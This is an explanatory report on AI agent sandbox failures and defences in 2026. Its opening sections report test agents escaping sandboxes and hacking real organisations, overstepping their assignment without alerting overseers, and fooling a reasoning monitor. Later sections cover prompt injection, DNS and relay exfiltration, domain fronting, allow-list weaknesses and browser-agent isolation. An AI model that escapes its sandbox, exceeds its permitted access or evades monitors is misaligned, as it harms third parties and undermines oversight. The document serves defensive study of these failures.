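Many security specialists saw the incident as an ordinary engineering failure. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard called the system "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of LangGuard AI, asked in The Stack why the test agents had access to a caching proxy at all. The Hugging Face part of the attack used old techniques and generated a lot of detectable activity. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*,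 Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar called it "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense".

OpenAI's own timeline strongly supports this reading, because the events in it can be explained without an unusually capable model. Many agents shared one credential, staff looked into an alert and let the run continue, and the tests restarted on a rebuilt version of the service that the agents had just taken over.

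The other reading is that the agents were unusually capable. They found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, and when OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, they found another route. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for cyber operations. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that people in the field had been doing it for years. He thought the models had changed, becoming powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

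The number of agents mattered too, because one agent could post a credential or technique that many others could use. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Many noted in their reasoning that hacking real companies had nothing to do with the assignment, but most of those continued.

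Part of the explanation is that some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent, so when they couldn't get the answer in the intended way, they kept looking for another way.

The leaks may also have taught the research model to look for more leaks. OpenAI trained it while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through Artifactory. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often and was sometimes rewarded for doing so.

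Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois thinks OpenAI relied too much on an assessment it made at the start of the test (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). A long-running agent gains access and tools as it works, and Alabi wants each change to prompt a new decision about whether the task should continue.

Poor engineering explains why the route existed and stayed open for two months, but not fully why blocking the known flaws failed so quickly. The remedy is still mostly engineering, because a test environment with no connection to Artifactory would have closed this route to any model, however capable. But engineers can no longer assume that a service is safe to share just because nobody has found a flaw in it yet.

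### Networks that nobody had closed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have had internet access. The review found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In August the company found a fourth, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

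An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet. Neither company noticed until the review in July.

After that, the models needed only common security mistakes, such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations in the first report, and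 neither had noticed anything.

The test instructions made matters worse, because their false statement about internet access gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the environment.

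In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that view in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with changes. Mythos 5 mostly carried on as the signs that it was on the real internet became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself in the original test, but it kept attacking in most reruns. Developers therefore can't rely on a model to stop when its sandbox is missing.

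Software that reads a model's reasoning may also miss a sandbox failure. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion. A plain check for traffic to public addresses doesn't have this weakness, since it doesn't use the model's text.

Meta and Google had similar cases. According to CTV News, Meta said in August that a mistake by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, according to Willison (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*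 (2026) separates the Meta and Anthropic cases, which came from configuration errors, from OpenAI's, where an agent had to exploit an unknown flaw to get out. Because several developers used the same testing company, a weakness in its setup could affect all of them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its cybersecurity tests now run by default in a sandbox that can connect only to the model, and the access keys are kept outside it. Testers must verify this setup before every evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that the task can be solved.

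Anthropic has added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found other sandbox mistakes that models had exploited. None had led to a break-in elsewhere, but such mistakes don't seem to be rare.

### What full isolation requires

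The failures of 2026 show that sandboxes don't always fully isolate agents, so it still matters whether an agent has been hijacked. No attacker had hijacked the agents in the OpenAI or Anthropic tests, but a sandbox applies the same limits whatever the agent is trying to do, so a hijacked agent would have had the same ways out.

The tests are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would try to escape, because their models were instructed to hack and ran without the usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's normal harness and instructions could reduce attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of the earlier rate. But that protection depends on the model continuing to follow its original instructions, and a prompt injection tries to make it follow different ones.

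A sandbox's limits must be in force before anyone can rely on them. A tester can check this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and has to repeat the check when the setup changes. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, advises companies to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have proved that it can't.

The kernel or the software that runs the virtual machine must also have no flaw that the agent can exploit. In SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from March 2026, models could identify and exploit weaknesses deliberately placed in containers. Outside a benchmark, OpenAI's agents escaped from a container on July 19 by using a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel.

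A second, independent barrier helps when the first one fails. On July 9 an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls were outside that machine and blocked the connection. The agent got past them only by exploiting Artifactory, which they allowed it to reach. Anything a sandboxed program can contact, including package services, Docker and the proxy that filters its traffic, is in effect part of the sandbox's boundary.

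The hardest requirement is that nothing the agent writes should run elsewhere, or influence a trusted program, until somebody has checked it. A coding agent can't avoid this problem, because people use it to produce code that will run somewhere else. A disposable virtual machine with no secrets, no internet connection and no shared services comes close to full isolation while the agent works. In the failing-build example, a hijacked agent in such a machine would find no secrets file to steal. But the programmer will eventually copy the repaired build script onto a computer that has one and run it, and the script could steal the file then.

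## Allow-lists for commands and network destinations

A coding agent with no internet connection can't send a secrets file to an attacker, but it also can't download a package, fetch a project from GitHub or call an outside service. A network allow-list lets the sandbox connect to a few named destinations and blocks the rest. A separate list specifies the shell commands the agent may run without asking for approval.

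Both lists match a name, either the host name of a site or the opening words of a command. Many of the known failures arise because what happens when the agent uses an allowed site or command depends on more than its name.

### How a network allow-list works

A filter is useful only if all traffic has to go through it. *Steerability via constraints* gives the full configuration of a sandbox for one developer's computer, with the agent usually in a virtual machine. The host computer's firewall allows the virtual machine only connections to a proxy outside it, simple connection tests, and the messages that assign a network address. The firewall also blocks private addresses, such as those of other devices on the developer's home or office network. Because the firewall runs on the host, a program that takes full control of the virtual machine still can't change the rules.

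Suppose the agent in the failing-build example finds that a package is missing:

1. The package installer asks the proxy to open a connection to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages.
2. The proxy compares the host name with its list. Here the list is a plain text file of patterns that covers PyPI, GitHub, Hugging Face, download servers for Arch Linux and the PyTorch machine-learning library, and a handful of services that run language models.
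3. PyPI is on the list, so the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions.
4. If a planted instruction then leads the agent to contact the attacker's address, the proxy finds no match and refuses.

Some proxies, including Claude Code's, can show the user an approval prompt for a new domain instead of refusing the connection. This is convenient but brings back the problem of approval fatigue. Browsing agents need a similar limit, which browsers can apply by origin (the scheme, host name and port that identify a site).

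Even this small configuration needs an exception, because the proxy's address falls inside one of the private ranges that the firewall blocks. The launch script adds a narrow rule to let the agent reach the proxy and removes the rule afterwards. *Steerability via constraints* describes the setup as a prototype and doesn't test how well the filter resists attack. It recommends moving to OpenShell, a sandbox from NVIDIA that has more features and has been tested more.

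Vercel, a cloud hosting company, instead has the host redirect every outbound connection and name lookup from the virtual machine to a firewall, so programs don't need proxy settings (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). The firewall can also handle connections to Postgres, a widely used database, as long as they are encrypted.

Vercel also lets the list change while the sandbox is running. A job can start with access to a package repository, lose it before any generated code runs, and get access to a single destination at the end to deliver its results. This shortens the time in which malicious code could use a permitted site, though it helps less when an agent keeps needing new packages as it works.

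A sandbox's default setting matters as much as its features. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a new Vercel sandbox has unrestricted internet access until the developer sets a policy. Similarly, setting a list of allowed hosts in a Cloudflare sandbox makes it refuse all others (Cloudflare, 2026).

### What a proxy can see in encrypted traffic

A program that opens an encrypted connection normally starts by sending the host name unencrypted, in a field called Server Name Indication. A server that hosts many sites needs this field to select the requested site. A filter can read the same field and allow or block the connection without decrypting anything.

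After that, the filter can detect little more than the amount and timing of the data. It can't detect which page the program requests, whether it is downloading or uploading a file, or which account it is using. The proxy in *Steerability via constraints* has these limits. It can allow or block GitHub as a whole, but it can't let the agent read the programmer's project while stopping it from publishing the secrets file in a stranger's project.

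The readable host name may also differ from the one inside the encrypted request. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a connection to a permitted site can sometimes deliver a request to another site on the same network, a technique called domain fronting. Vercel says that many providers reject such mismatched requests, but that its firewall doesn't prevent them by default. The company recommends listing narrow host names that serve a single purpose and don't share infrastructure with other sites.

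A proxy that decrypts traffic can see all of its contents. To allow this, the sandbox operator creates a certificate authority, which certifies the identity of websites, and configures the programs in the sandbox to trust it. The proxy can then present itself as the destination, read the request, encrypt it again and send it on. Cloudflare creates a separate authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key outside the sandbox, so code in one sandbox can't use the key to read another's traffic.

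If the proxy decrypts traffic, a rule can cover the type of request and the exact path as well as the host. The developer could allow downloads from a site but refuse uploads, or allow only one part of a service. OpenShell supports rules like this. But the proxy then handles passwords and private data in readable form. *Steerability via constraints* avoids this by leaving traffic encrypted, while Vercel decrypts only the traffic to domains whose rules require it.

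Detailed rules are also easier to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, a developer can attach a rule to one path on a permitted domain, for example to add an access key to requests there. Requests to other paths on that domain still go through, without the key. To block them, the developer has to add a final rule that rejects everything the earlier rules didn't match. The order matters because only the first matching rule applies, so a general rule placed first would keep the later ones from taking effect.

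Rules based on IP addresses can also override host-name rules. Vercel offers address rules for older systems that don't use this kind of encryption. A program can connect to any address in a permitted range without naming a host, so if the range covers the whole internet, the list of domains no longer restricts anything.

### Allow, ask and deny rules for commands

Command rules determine which commands an agent may run. Claude Code has three kinds. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule shows the user an approval prompt, and an allow rule lets the command run without one. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. If a user allows all Git commands but denies the one that sends changes to a server, Claude Code still blocks that command.

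These rules interact with the permission mode, which sets how much the agent can do by default. According to Anthropic, deny rules hold even in the mode that bypasses permission checks, while allow rules have no effect there because the commands they match would run anyway. Ask rules still prompt the user when a model judge is reviewing actions. Allow rules generally apply before the judge, so a matching command runs without review.

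In an ordinary session, Claude Code's allow rules list the commands that can run without review, and a command that matches none of them goes to the user or the judge for approval. The rules work more like a strict allow-list in unattended runs. In recent versions, when a script starts Claude Code without choosing a permission mode, the software refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

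The main weakness of command rules is that many check only the opening words of a command. A rule that permits everything beginning with "python" also permits deleting files, reading passwords and contacting a server, because Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives.

Narrower rules can be just as permissive. A user might allow only the command that runs a project's tests, but the agent can edit the test files. As with Docker Compose, the agent can change what the permitted command does without changing the command itself.

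To match commands more accurately, the software has to work out what the shell will do with them. One Claude Code mode automatically approves a few common file commands, including those that move and delete files, but only inside the project and any folders the user adds. The software has to check where each path leads, because a link inside the project can point to a file elsewhere. It also has to recognise helper programs, such as "timeout", that exist only to run another command. In PowerShell, the Windows command language, it asks the user about some arguments that contain a quotation mark because it can't parse them reliably.

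All this work covers a small set of simple commands. Determining what an arbitrary Python program does before running it would be far harder, so it makes sense to confine such programs with a sandbox rather than rely on a rule about their names.

Even when a rule matches the right command, the command's text may not show whether it is safe to run. A Git command that sends code to a server often doesn't name the destination, so a rule that checks only the text can't distinguish a private repository from a public one. Anthropic's Claude Code now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted and passes the answer to its model judge.

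### The rules people write

Users mostly write broad rules. According to Anthropic's June 2026 figure, 49.5% of active command-line users had a shell allow rule. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command.

Anthropic doesn't say whether those two percentages refer to all active users or only to those who had written a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything if the percentages cover all active users, but if they cover only rule-writers, about half wrote such a rule, or roughly 24% of active users. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

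At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among "a sizable minority" of internal Codex users, who allowed every command beginning with "python". They don't give a number. In Codex, an allow rule lets the command run outside the sandbox, so a user who adds this rule to avoid a prompt also removes the limits on files and the network for any Python program the agent writes.

Both groups include many professional programmers, who would know that Python can run any code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people allow it anyway because repeated approvals are inconvenient. An agent writes a slightly different script each time, so a rule for one exact command soon stops matching. Allowing the interpreter is the quickest way to end the prompts.

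When its model judge is on, Anthropic's Claude Code ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run arbitrary code, and those commands go to the judge instead. The rules stay in the user's settings and take effect again when the user switches to another mode. Other developers try to avoid broad standing rules by generating narrow ones for each task.

### Permitted sites that attackers can use

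A network allow-list usually includes sites that attackers can also use. GitHub, Hugging Face and cloud storage services let anybody open an account and receive files. If an agent can upload to such a site, an attacker can plant an instruction to upload data to the attacker's account, and a filter that checks only the host name will allow the connection. Vercel warns that access to a domain can allow data theft unless the developer also restricts the permissions or sessions attached to it.

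The obvious fix is to make the allow-list entry narrower. Tuttle recommends allowing one storage area instead of a whole cloud provider, which works when the area has its own host name. Otherwise, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and check the path. A proxy that supplies credentials can also replace any access key the program sends with the owner's key. The upload would then use the owner's account and permissions, although those permissions may still let the agent publish a file that anyone can read.

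A site can also change hands after somebody approves it. In September 2025 the security firm Noma reported a case it called ForcedLeak, which affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Salesforce's list of trusted sites included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought it for about five dollars and showed that an instruction planted in a web form for sales enquiries could lead the agent to send customer records there. Salesforce regained control of the domain and began blocking its agents from sending data to addresses outside a trusted list.

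The filter in that case may have matched the name perfectly, but the list was wrong because the domain had been approved when someone else owned it. Whoever maintains an allow-list therefore has to remove domains that nobody uses any more and check who controls the others, however carefully the matching code is written.

Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a more recent flaw in Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents in isolation. Developers can add third-party kits to the agent and approve the sites where each kit may use their access keys. The software recorded the approved sites but didn't check the destination again on later runs. A malicious update to a kit could therefore change the destination and receive the developer's real key without a new approval prompt.

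SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. The keys were kept outside the sandbox, but the trusted part of the system could still be made to send them to the wrong place. The logs didn't show that Docker had added a key to the request, so a theft would have looked like normal activity. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026.

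### Name lookups and faulty filters

Before a program connects to a site, it usually sends a name server a request for the site's numerical address. The request contains the host name and eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive small pieces of data in the names that a sandboxed program looks up. The program never has to connect to the attacker's server, so a filter that checks only connections does not detect the leak.

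The security firm BeyondTrust found this channel in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs code for agents. According to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, Amazon has since changed its documentation, and customers shouldn't assume the service's sandbox mode blocks all outbound traffic. The warning in the documentation doesn't close the channel for anyone who still uses that mode.

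In September 2025, Sonrai Security reported that code in the same service's sandbox could also get cloud credentials from a special address inside the virtual machine. This didn't require internet access, so a filter has to cover internal addresses as well as the public network.

Preventing leaks through name lookups is fairly simple if the designer remembers to do it. The virtual machine in *Steerability via constraints* can't contact a name server directly, so the proxy looks up the addresses of permitted sites. Vercel applies its list of domains to lookups as well as connections. But if a developer permits only IP address ranges, even private ones, Vercel allows all lookups. Its setting that denies all traffic also blocks lookups.

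Other faults are in the filter's own code. Tuttle lists an empty allow-list that lets everything through and a host name that two parts of the system interpret differently. The second fault affected Claude Code. The researcher Aonan Guan found that the filter could treat a malformed host name as part of a permitted domain, while the software that looked up the address treated it as a different host. This could have let a hijacked agent send data to a site the user had never approved.

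According to Guan, Claude Code version 2.1.90 fixed the flaw. Penligent reports that Anthropic told SecurityWeek its security team had found and fixed it before Guan reported it. Users of older versions had a list that looked correct in their settings but still failed. The general fix is to interpret the name once, reject anything malformed, and use the same result for both the check and the connection.

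A flaw found in Vercel's own product is harder to repair. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports research that the security startup AIR published on October 12, 2026. AIR showed that an agent in a Vercel sandbox could exploit how an approved server handles digital certificates to make that server contact an attacker's server and send it data. The sandbox never connected to the attacker, and AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that "from the sandbox perspective, everything looked fine".

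By then, Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to work out how to patch the flaw. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but couldn't rule that out. AIR benefits from the publicity, and its demonstration doesn't show how often agents would use the method unprompted. Still, the type of weakness is real. OpenAI's agents used Artifactory in much the same way in July, and Tuttle had warned in August about attackers turning trusted services into relays.

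A shorter allow-list reduces the risk of relaying, because any permitted server might forward data elsewhere. The filter can't track where a permitted server sends data, so the developer also has to consider which outside servers each permitted one can contact.

### Written rules compared with an enforced gate

Many projects state their limits on an agent in a text file that the harness adds to its prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests regardless of what the agent has read. The gate used a fixed table of forbidden requests, with no language model, and logged each request it blocked.

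Dhuri compared three agents: Claude Code, Codex, and the open-source OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri turned off their approval prompts and ran them in containers that could reach only the model's provider and a mock service. In the first of four kinds of task, the approved route rejected the agent's request, but an old route marked "do not use" would have completed the task. The second kind gave the agent access to a destructive administrator command and a powerful access token that it didn't need. The third contained a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address. In the fourth, a project file recommended a software package that didn't exist.

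Dhuri built five small projects for each kind of task. Every agent attempted each project once with no rules file, once with a file of about 300 words that included a rule against the forbidden action, and once with a neutral file of similar length. This gave 15 runs for each combination of task and file. The table shows the number of runs in which an agent made the forbidden request or added the package.

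| Forbidden action | No file, gate on | Rules file, gate on | Neutral file, no gate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Use the old route | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Call the destructive command | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Follow the planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Add the invented package (no gate in any run) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Behind the gate, agents tried to cross a limit in 5 of 90 runs. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. Without the gate, the forbidden request reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs. The service rejected the three destructive requests, and one of the requests to the planted address didn't include the token. Counting the package, agents completed a forbidden action in 4 of 60 runs with the neutral file, two by Codex and two by OpenCode.

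These numbers are not enough to tell whether the rules file works. Dhuri planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but because of a script error, every run with the rules file or no file in the first three kinds of task had the gate on. The only runs without the gate in those tasks used the neutral file. Three attempts without the rules file and two with it are also too few to reveal a difference. The gate's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dhuri wrote both the forbidden requests and the table that blocked them.

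There is slight evidence that the file made one agent, OpenCode, less likely to use access tokens it had found. In the destructive tasks, OpenCode used such a token in all five runs without the file. In the five runs with the file, it tried only once, using an administrator token from a backup file on the destructive command, and the gate stopped the attempt before the token reached the service.

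The clearest result was a side effect of the rules file, which lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7% in a separate set of ordinary programming tasks. One rule called for a safeguard against processing the same request twice, such as a repeated payment. Codex added this safeguard where the task didn't call for it, which broke the tests. With the same file, the scores of three other agents, including Google's Gemini CLI, changed by less than 2.5 points. The effect of a written rule depends on how each model interprets it, so a team that changes models may get different behaviour from the same file.

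The gate had no such problem of interpretation, but it could block only what Dhuri had listed. That was safe in a test with one known forbidden action per task. In a real project, such a table would be incomplete, like Antigravity's macOS profile. A team can instead refuse everything that isn't on an allow-list, and then has to add each legitimate destination the agent turns out to need.

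## Limits on the sites a browsing agent may read and act on

A coding agent can often work in a virtual machine that holds no secrets. This is harder for a browsing agent, because people ask it to do things that need their accounts, such as booking travel or ordering groceries. If it works in the user's own browser, it is already signed in to many of those accounts. According to Google's help page for Chrome's agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent can use every site the user can, including signed-in ones, and may share personal information with the sites it visits.

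Many tasks also involve several sites. Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. An allow-list would have to include both sites, and it wouldn't stop a planted instruction on one from changing what the agent does on the other.

### How an agent undoes the same-origin policy

Browsers already enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one page from reading or changing a page from a different origin. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the HTML standard, gives the example of a bank's page that tries to inspect a charity's page and gets a security error. The policy also covers embedded frames, which are areas of a page that show content from somewhere else. These often hold advertisements, and an ad from another origin can't read the page around it.

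The same-origin policy restricts the code in web pages, but not an agent, which can read one site and then type into another, as a user can. If the agent obeys an instruction planted in an ad, it can read the surrounding page and give its contents to the attacker, which the ad's own code couldn't do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

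Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents in early 2026. Four could read embedded frames from other origins: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't appear to receive the contents of frames at all, although the one in Edge could read other open tabs without asking. The researchers demonstrated data theft in Atlas, both from page to frame and from frame to page. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions for these attacks, but the researchers found no planted instruction that worked on them and didn't try to develop a sophisticated one.

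OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete injection attack. In July 2026 the company announced it would close Atlas and move its browsing features into the ChatGPT app (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). The Atlas result therefore doesn't describe a current product, but any agent that reads several origins at once can have the same weakness.

Agents can also mix information from different origins when nobody has planted an instruction. After reading many test pages about a fictional Alice, Comet could list all the animals she liked by combining pages from different sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a false phone number for the user's bank could enter an agent's memory from a phishing page in the same way, and the agent could later give that number as the real one.

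*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) identifies two other protections that agents weaken. Websites remove scripts from comments and reviews before displaying them, but this doesn't remove instructions written in ordinary language. Many of the web's other checks rely on a person having seen the page and chosen to click.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's response is Agent Origin Sets, which apply the separation of origins to the agent. In the design Parker described in December 2025, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent can read sites in the read-only set, and it can also click and type on sites in the read-writable set. It gets no web content from other origins, except pages the user has chosen to share.

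Chrome treats an embedded frame according to the frame's own origin. If that origin is in neither set, Chrome doesn't send the frame to the model, which receives only the relevant parts of the page the user sees. An instruction planted in an excluded ad never reaches the model, so it can't redirect the agent.

During a task, the model that chooses the agent's next step, called the planner, can propose new origins. A separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. For new pages, the gating function is a variant of the User Alignment Critic, Chrome's model judge. It never sees page content, so an attacker can't plant an instruction for it on a page. The same check applies when a page redirects the browser to a new origin.

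But the planner has already read untrusted pages when it proposes sites. An instruction planted in one of those pages could lead it to propose an attacker's site with a plausible name, and the gating function would have to judge that site without seeing its contents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome determines relevance or how well that decision resists malicious input.

A hijacked agent could also leak private information just by opening a link, because the site receives the full address, including any text the agent added to it. Chrome has a fixed check that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. An address the model made up to carry a user's data would fail this check.

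OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a similar check against publicly known addresses. OpenAI also built a safeguard called Safe Url, which checks whether an outgoing request contains information from the conversation. If it finds any, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. However, checks on addresses don't restrict what an agent types into a form on a permitted site.

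### A grocery order under the full design

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe from an online grocer. Chrome would probably divide the origins like this:

| Origin | Set | What the agent can do there |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Recipe site | Read-only | Read the list of ingredients |
| Grocer | Read-writable | Read product pages and reviews, fill the cart |
| Ad company with a frame on the recipe page | Neither | Nothing, because the model doesn't see the frame |
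| The user's webmail and bank | Neither | Nothing, even if the user is signed in |

An attacker has posted a review containing an instruction on the grocer's site. The review comes from the grocer's own origin, so the agent reads it along with the price and description. If the agent obeys, it could order the wrong product or ten of the right one. It could also look up the user's home address and past orders, then post them in a review for the attacker to read. The origin sets would allow all of this, because they let the agent read and type on the grocer's site.

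The hijacked agent couldn't open the user's email or bank account unless the gating function wrongly approved it. It also couldn't post anything on the recipe site, or send the home address to the attacker's server by putting it in a link.

The origin sets therefore confine most of the damage to the grocer's account and any information the agent already has. That information may include more than the recipe, because Google notes that the agent can use data from connected apps such as Google Workspace. A hijacked agent could type that data into the grocer's site too.

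Protecting the user from the review requires limits within a single origin. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) proposes a system that labels the parts of a page with permissions for the current task, hides some content from the agent and restricts the agent's actions. The labels can be wrong, because the system has to interpret a page that may contain an attacker's text. It limits the effect of such mistakes by allowing labels only to reduce privileges. Villa and Tan report that the system substantially reduced the success of published attacks, including versions adapted to the defence, while the agent could still do its ordinary tasks.

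*ceLLMate* (2025) intercepts the browser's traffic and applies access rules written for each site. A rule could let the agent add items to a cart but not post a review. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that this relies on web developers to write the rules correctly.

### What Chrome has shipped

Chrome's first release had a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. With a single set, Chrome can't let the agent read the recipe site without also letting it type there. In the early 2026 test, Chrome with Gemini read frames from other origins, which is consistent with a missing read-only set. But the test consisted mostly of requests to summarize a page or answer questions about it, and these may follow different rules from a browsing task.

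Google's later descriptions don't show whether Chrome has added the second set. In *Future Mode Part 2*, an August post for business customers, Berschadski (2026) says Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but doesn't mention separate sets for reading and writing.

The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, shows some default settings from one point in development. The code enforced a block list and asked the user before the agent opened a sensitive site, but confirmation for other new origins was off. According to comments in the code, engineers could turn it on and let either a server or the user decide, or record the server's answer without acting on it. A screenshot method with a setting for removing other sites' frames was also off.

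These are defaults in an undated snapshot of the code, and Google can change such settings for released versions of Chrome. The code shows that engineers had built a check on new origins, but it doesn't show how many users now have it.

### Confirmations for purchases, messages and sign-ins

Some consequential actions, such as paying at the grocer's checkout, happen on a site the agent has to use. Chrome asks the user to confirm these actions or take over.

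Parker describes three kinds of confirmation. Chrome checks sites against a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking or medical sites, and asks the user before the agent opens one. It also asks before using Google Password Manager to sign in, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" and get permission or ask the user to complete the step.

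A purchase is harder to detect than a site on a list, because a model may have to recognise that a button marked "Continue" places an order. Google says its agent aims to ask the user before other steps too, including submitting a web form or changing the user's data. The agent may also ask users to accept terms of service or create an account themselves. Google warns that the agent could still complete a purchase without permission, and holds the user responsible if it does.

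Berschadski writes more confidently that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. The help page is probably the better guide to what users can rely on, because it says the agent may fail to ask for approval. In the grocery example, a confirmation before the agent submits a form could prevent the public review, if the agent asks and the user reads what the agent is about to post.

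The table separates the decisions Chrome makes with fixed code from those that depend on a model's judgment:

| Decision | Made by |
| :- | :- |
| Whether an origin is already in a permitted set | Code |
| Whether an address written by the model is known and public | Code |
| Whether a site is on the sensitive list | Code |
| Whether to use a saved password | The user, when Chrome asks |
| Whether a new origin is relevant to the task | Model |
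| Whether a click would make a purchase or have another serious effect | Largely a model |
| Whether a page contains a planted instruction | Model |

The list of sensitive sites may omit a small clinic's site. A model also helps choose which sites belong in the origin sets, and if it wrongly accepts an attacker's site, the code will let the agent type there.

### OpenAI's browser agents

OpenAI relies more on the user to approve sites. It now offers a cloud browser, a browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, and an extension for the user's own copy of Chrome.

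The cloud browser runs on a separate computer and doesn't use the tabs, cookies or saved passwords on the user's device, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. A hijacked agent in this browser can use only the accounts the user has signed in to there. These sign-ins last until they expire or the user clears them, so more accounts may become exposed as the user gives the agent more tasks.

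When a site requires a password, ChatGPT pauses and shows a sign-in form. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. The user's entries go directly to the remote browser, and the agent's model can't see them.

By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve each new site. The user can instead let ChatGPT review addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Even on an allowed site, the user must separately confirm a payment, a booking or any other action that would be hard to reverse.

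The browser in the desktop app also keeps its own sign-ins and asks about new sites, as OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes. For tasks that need accounts the user is already signed in to, OpenAI offers a Chrome extension, described in its *Codex Chrome extension*. Chrome may ask the user to let this extension read and change data on all websites, so the narrower limits come from Codex. Codex asks before using a new host, and the user can allow it for the current chat or permanently. Codex also asks each time it needs the browsing history, and the user can't approve this permanently.

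OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that lets a separate reviewer model, instead of the user, decide whether to approve Codex's requests to open new sites.

Site permissions don't control how data moves between permitted sites. If a user approves both webmail and a shop, the permissions alone don't stop the agent from copying an email into the shop's contact form. Chrome's full design lets data move from a read-only site to a writable one but not back.

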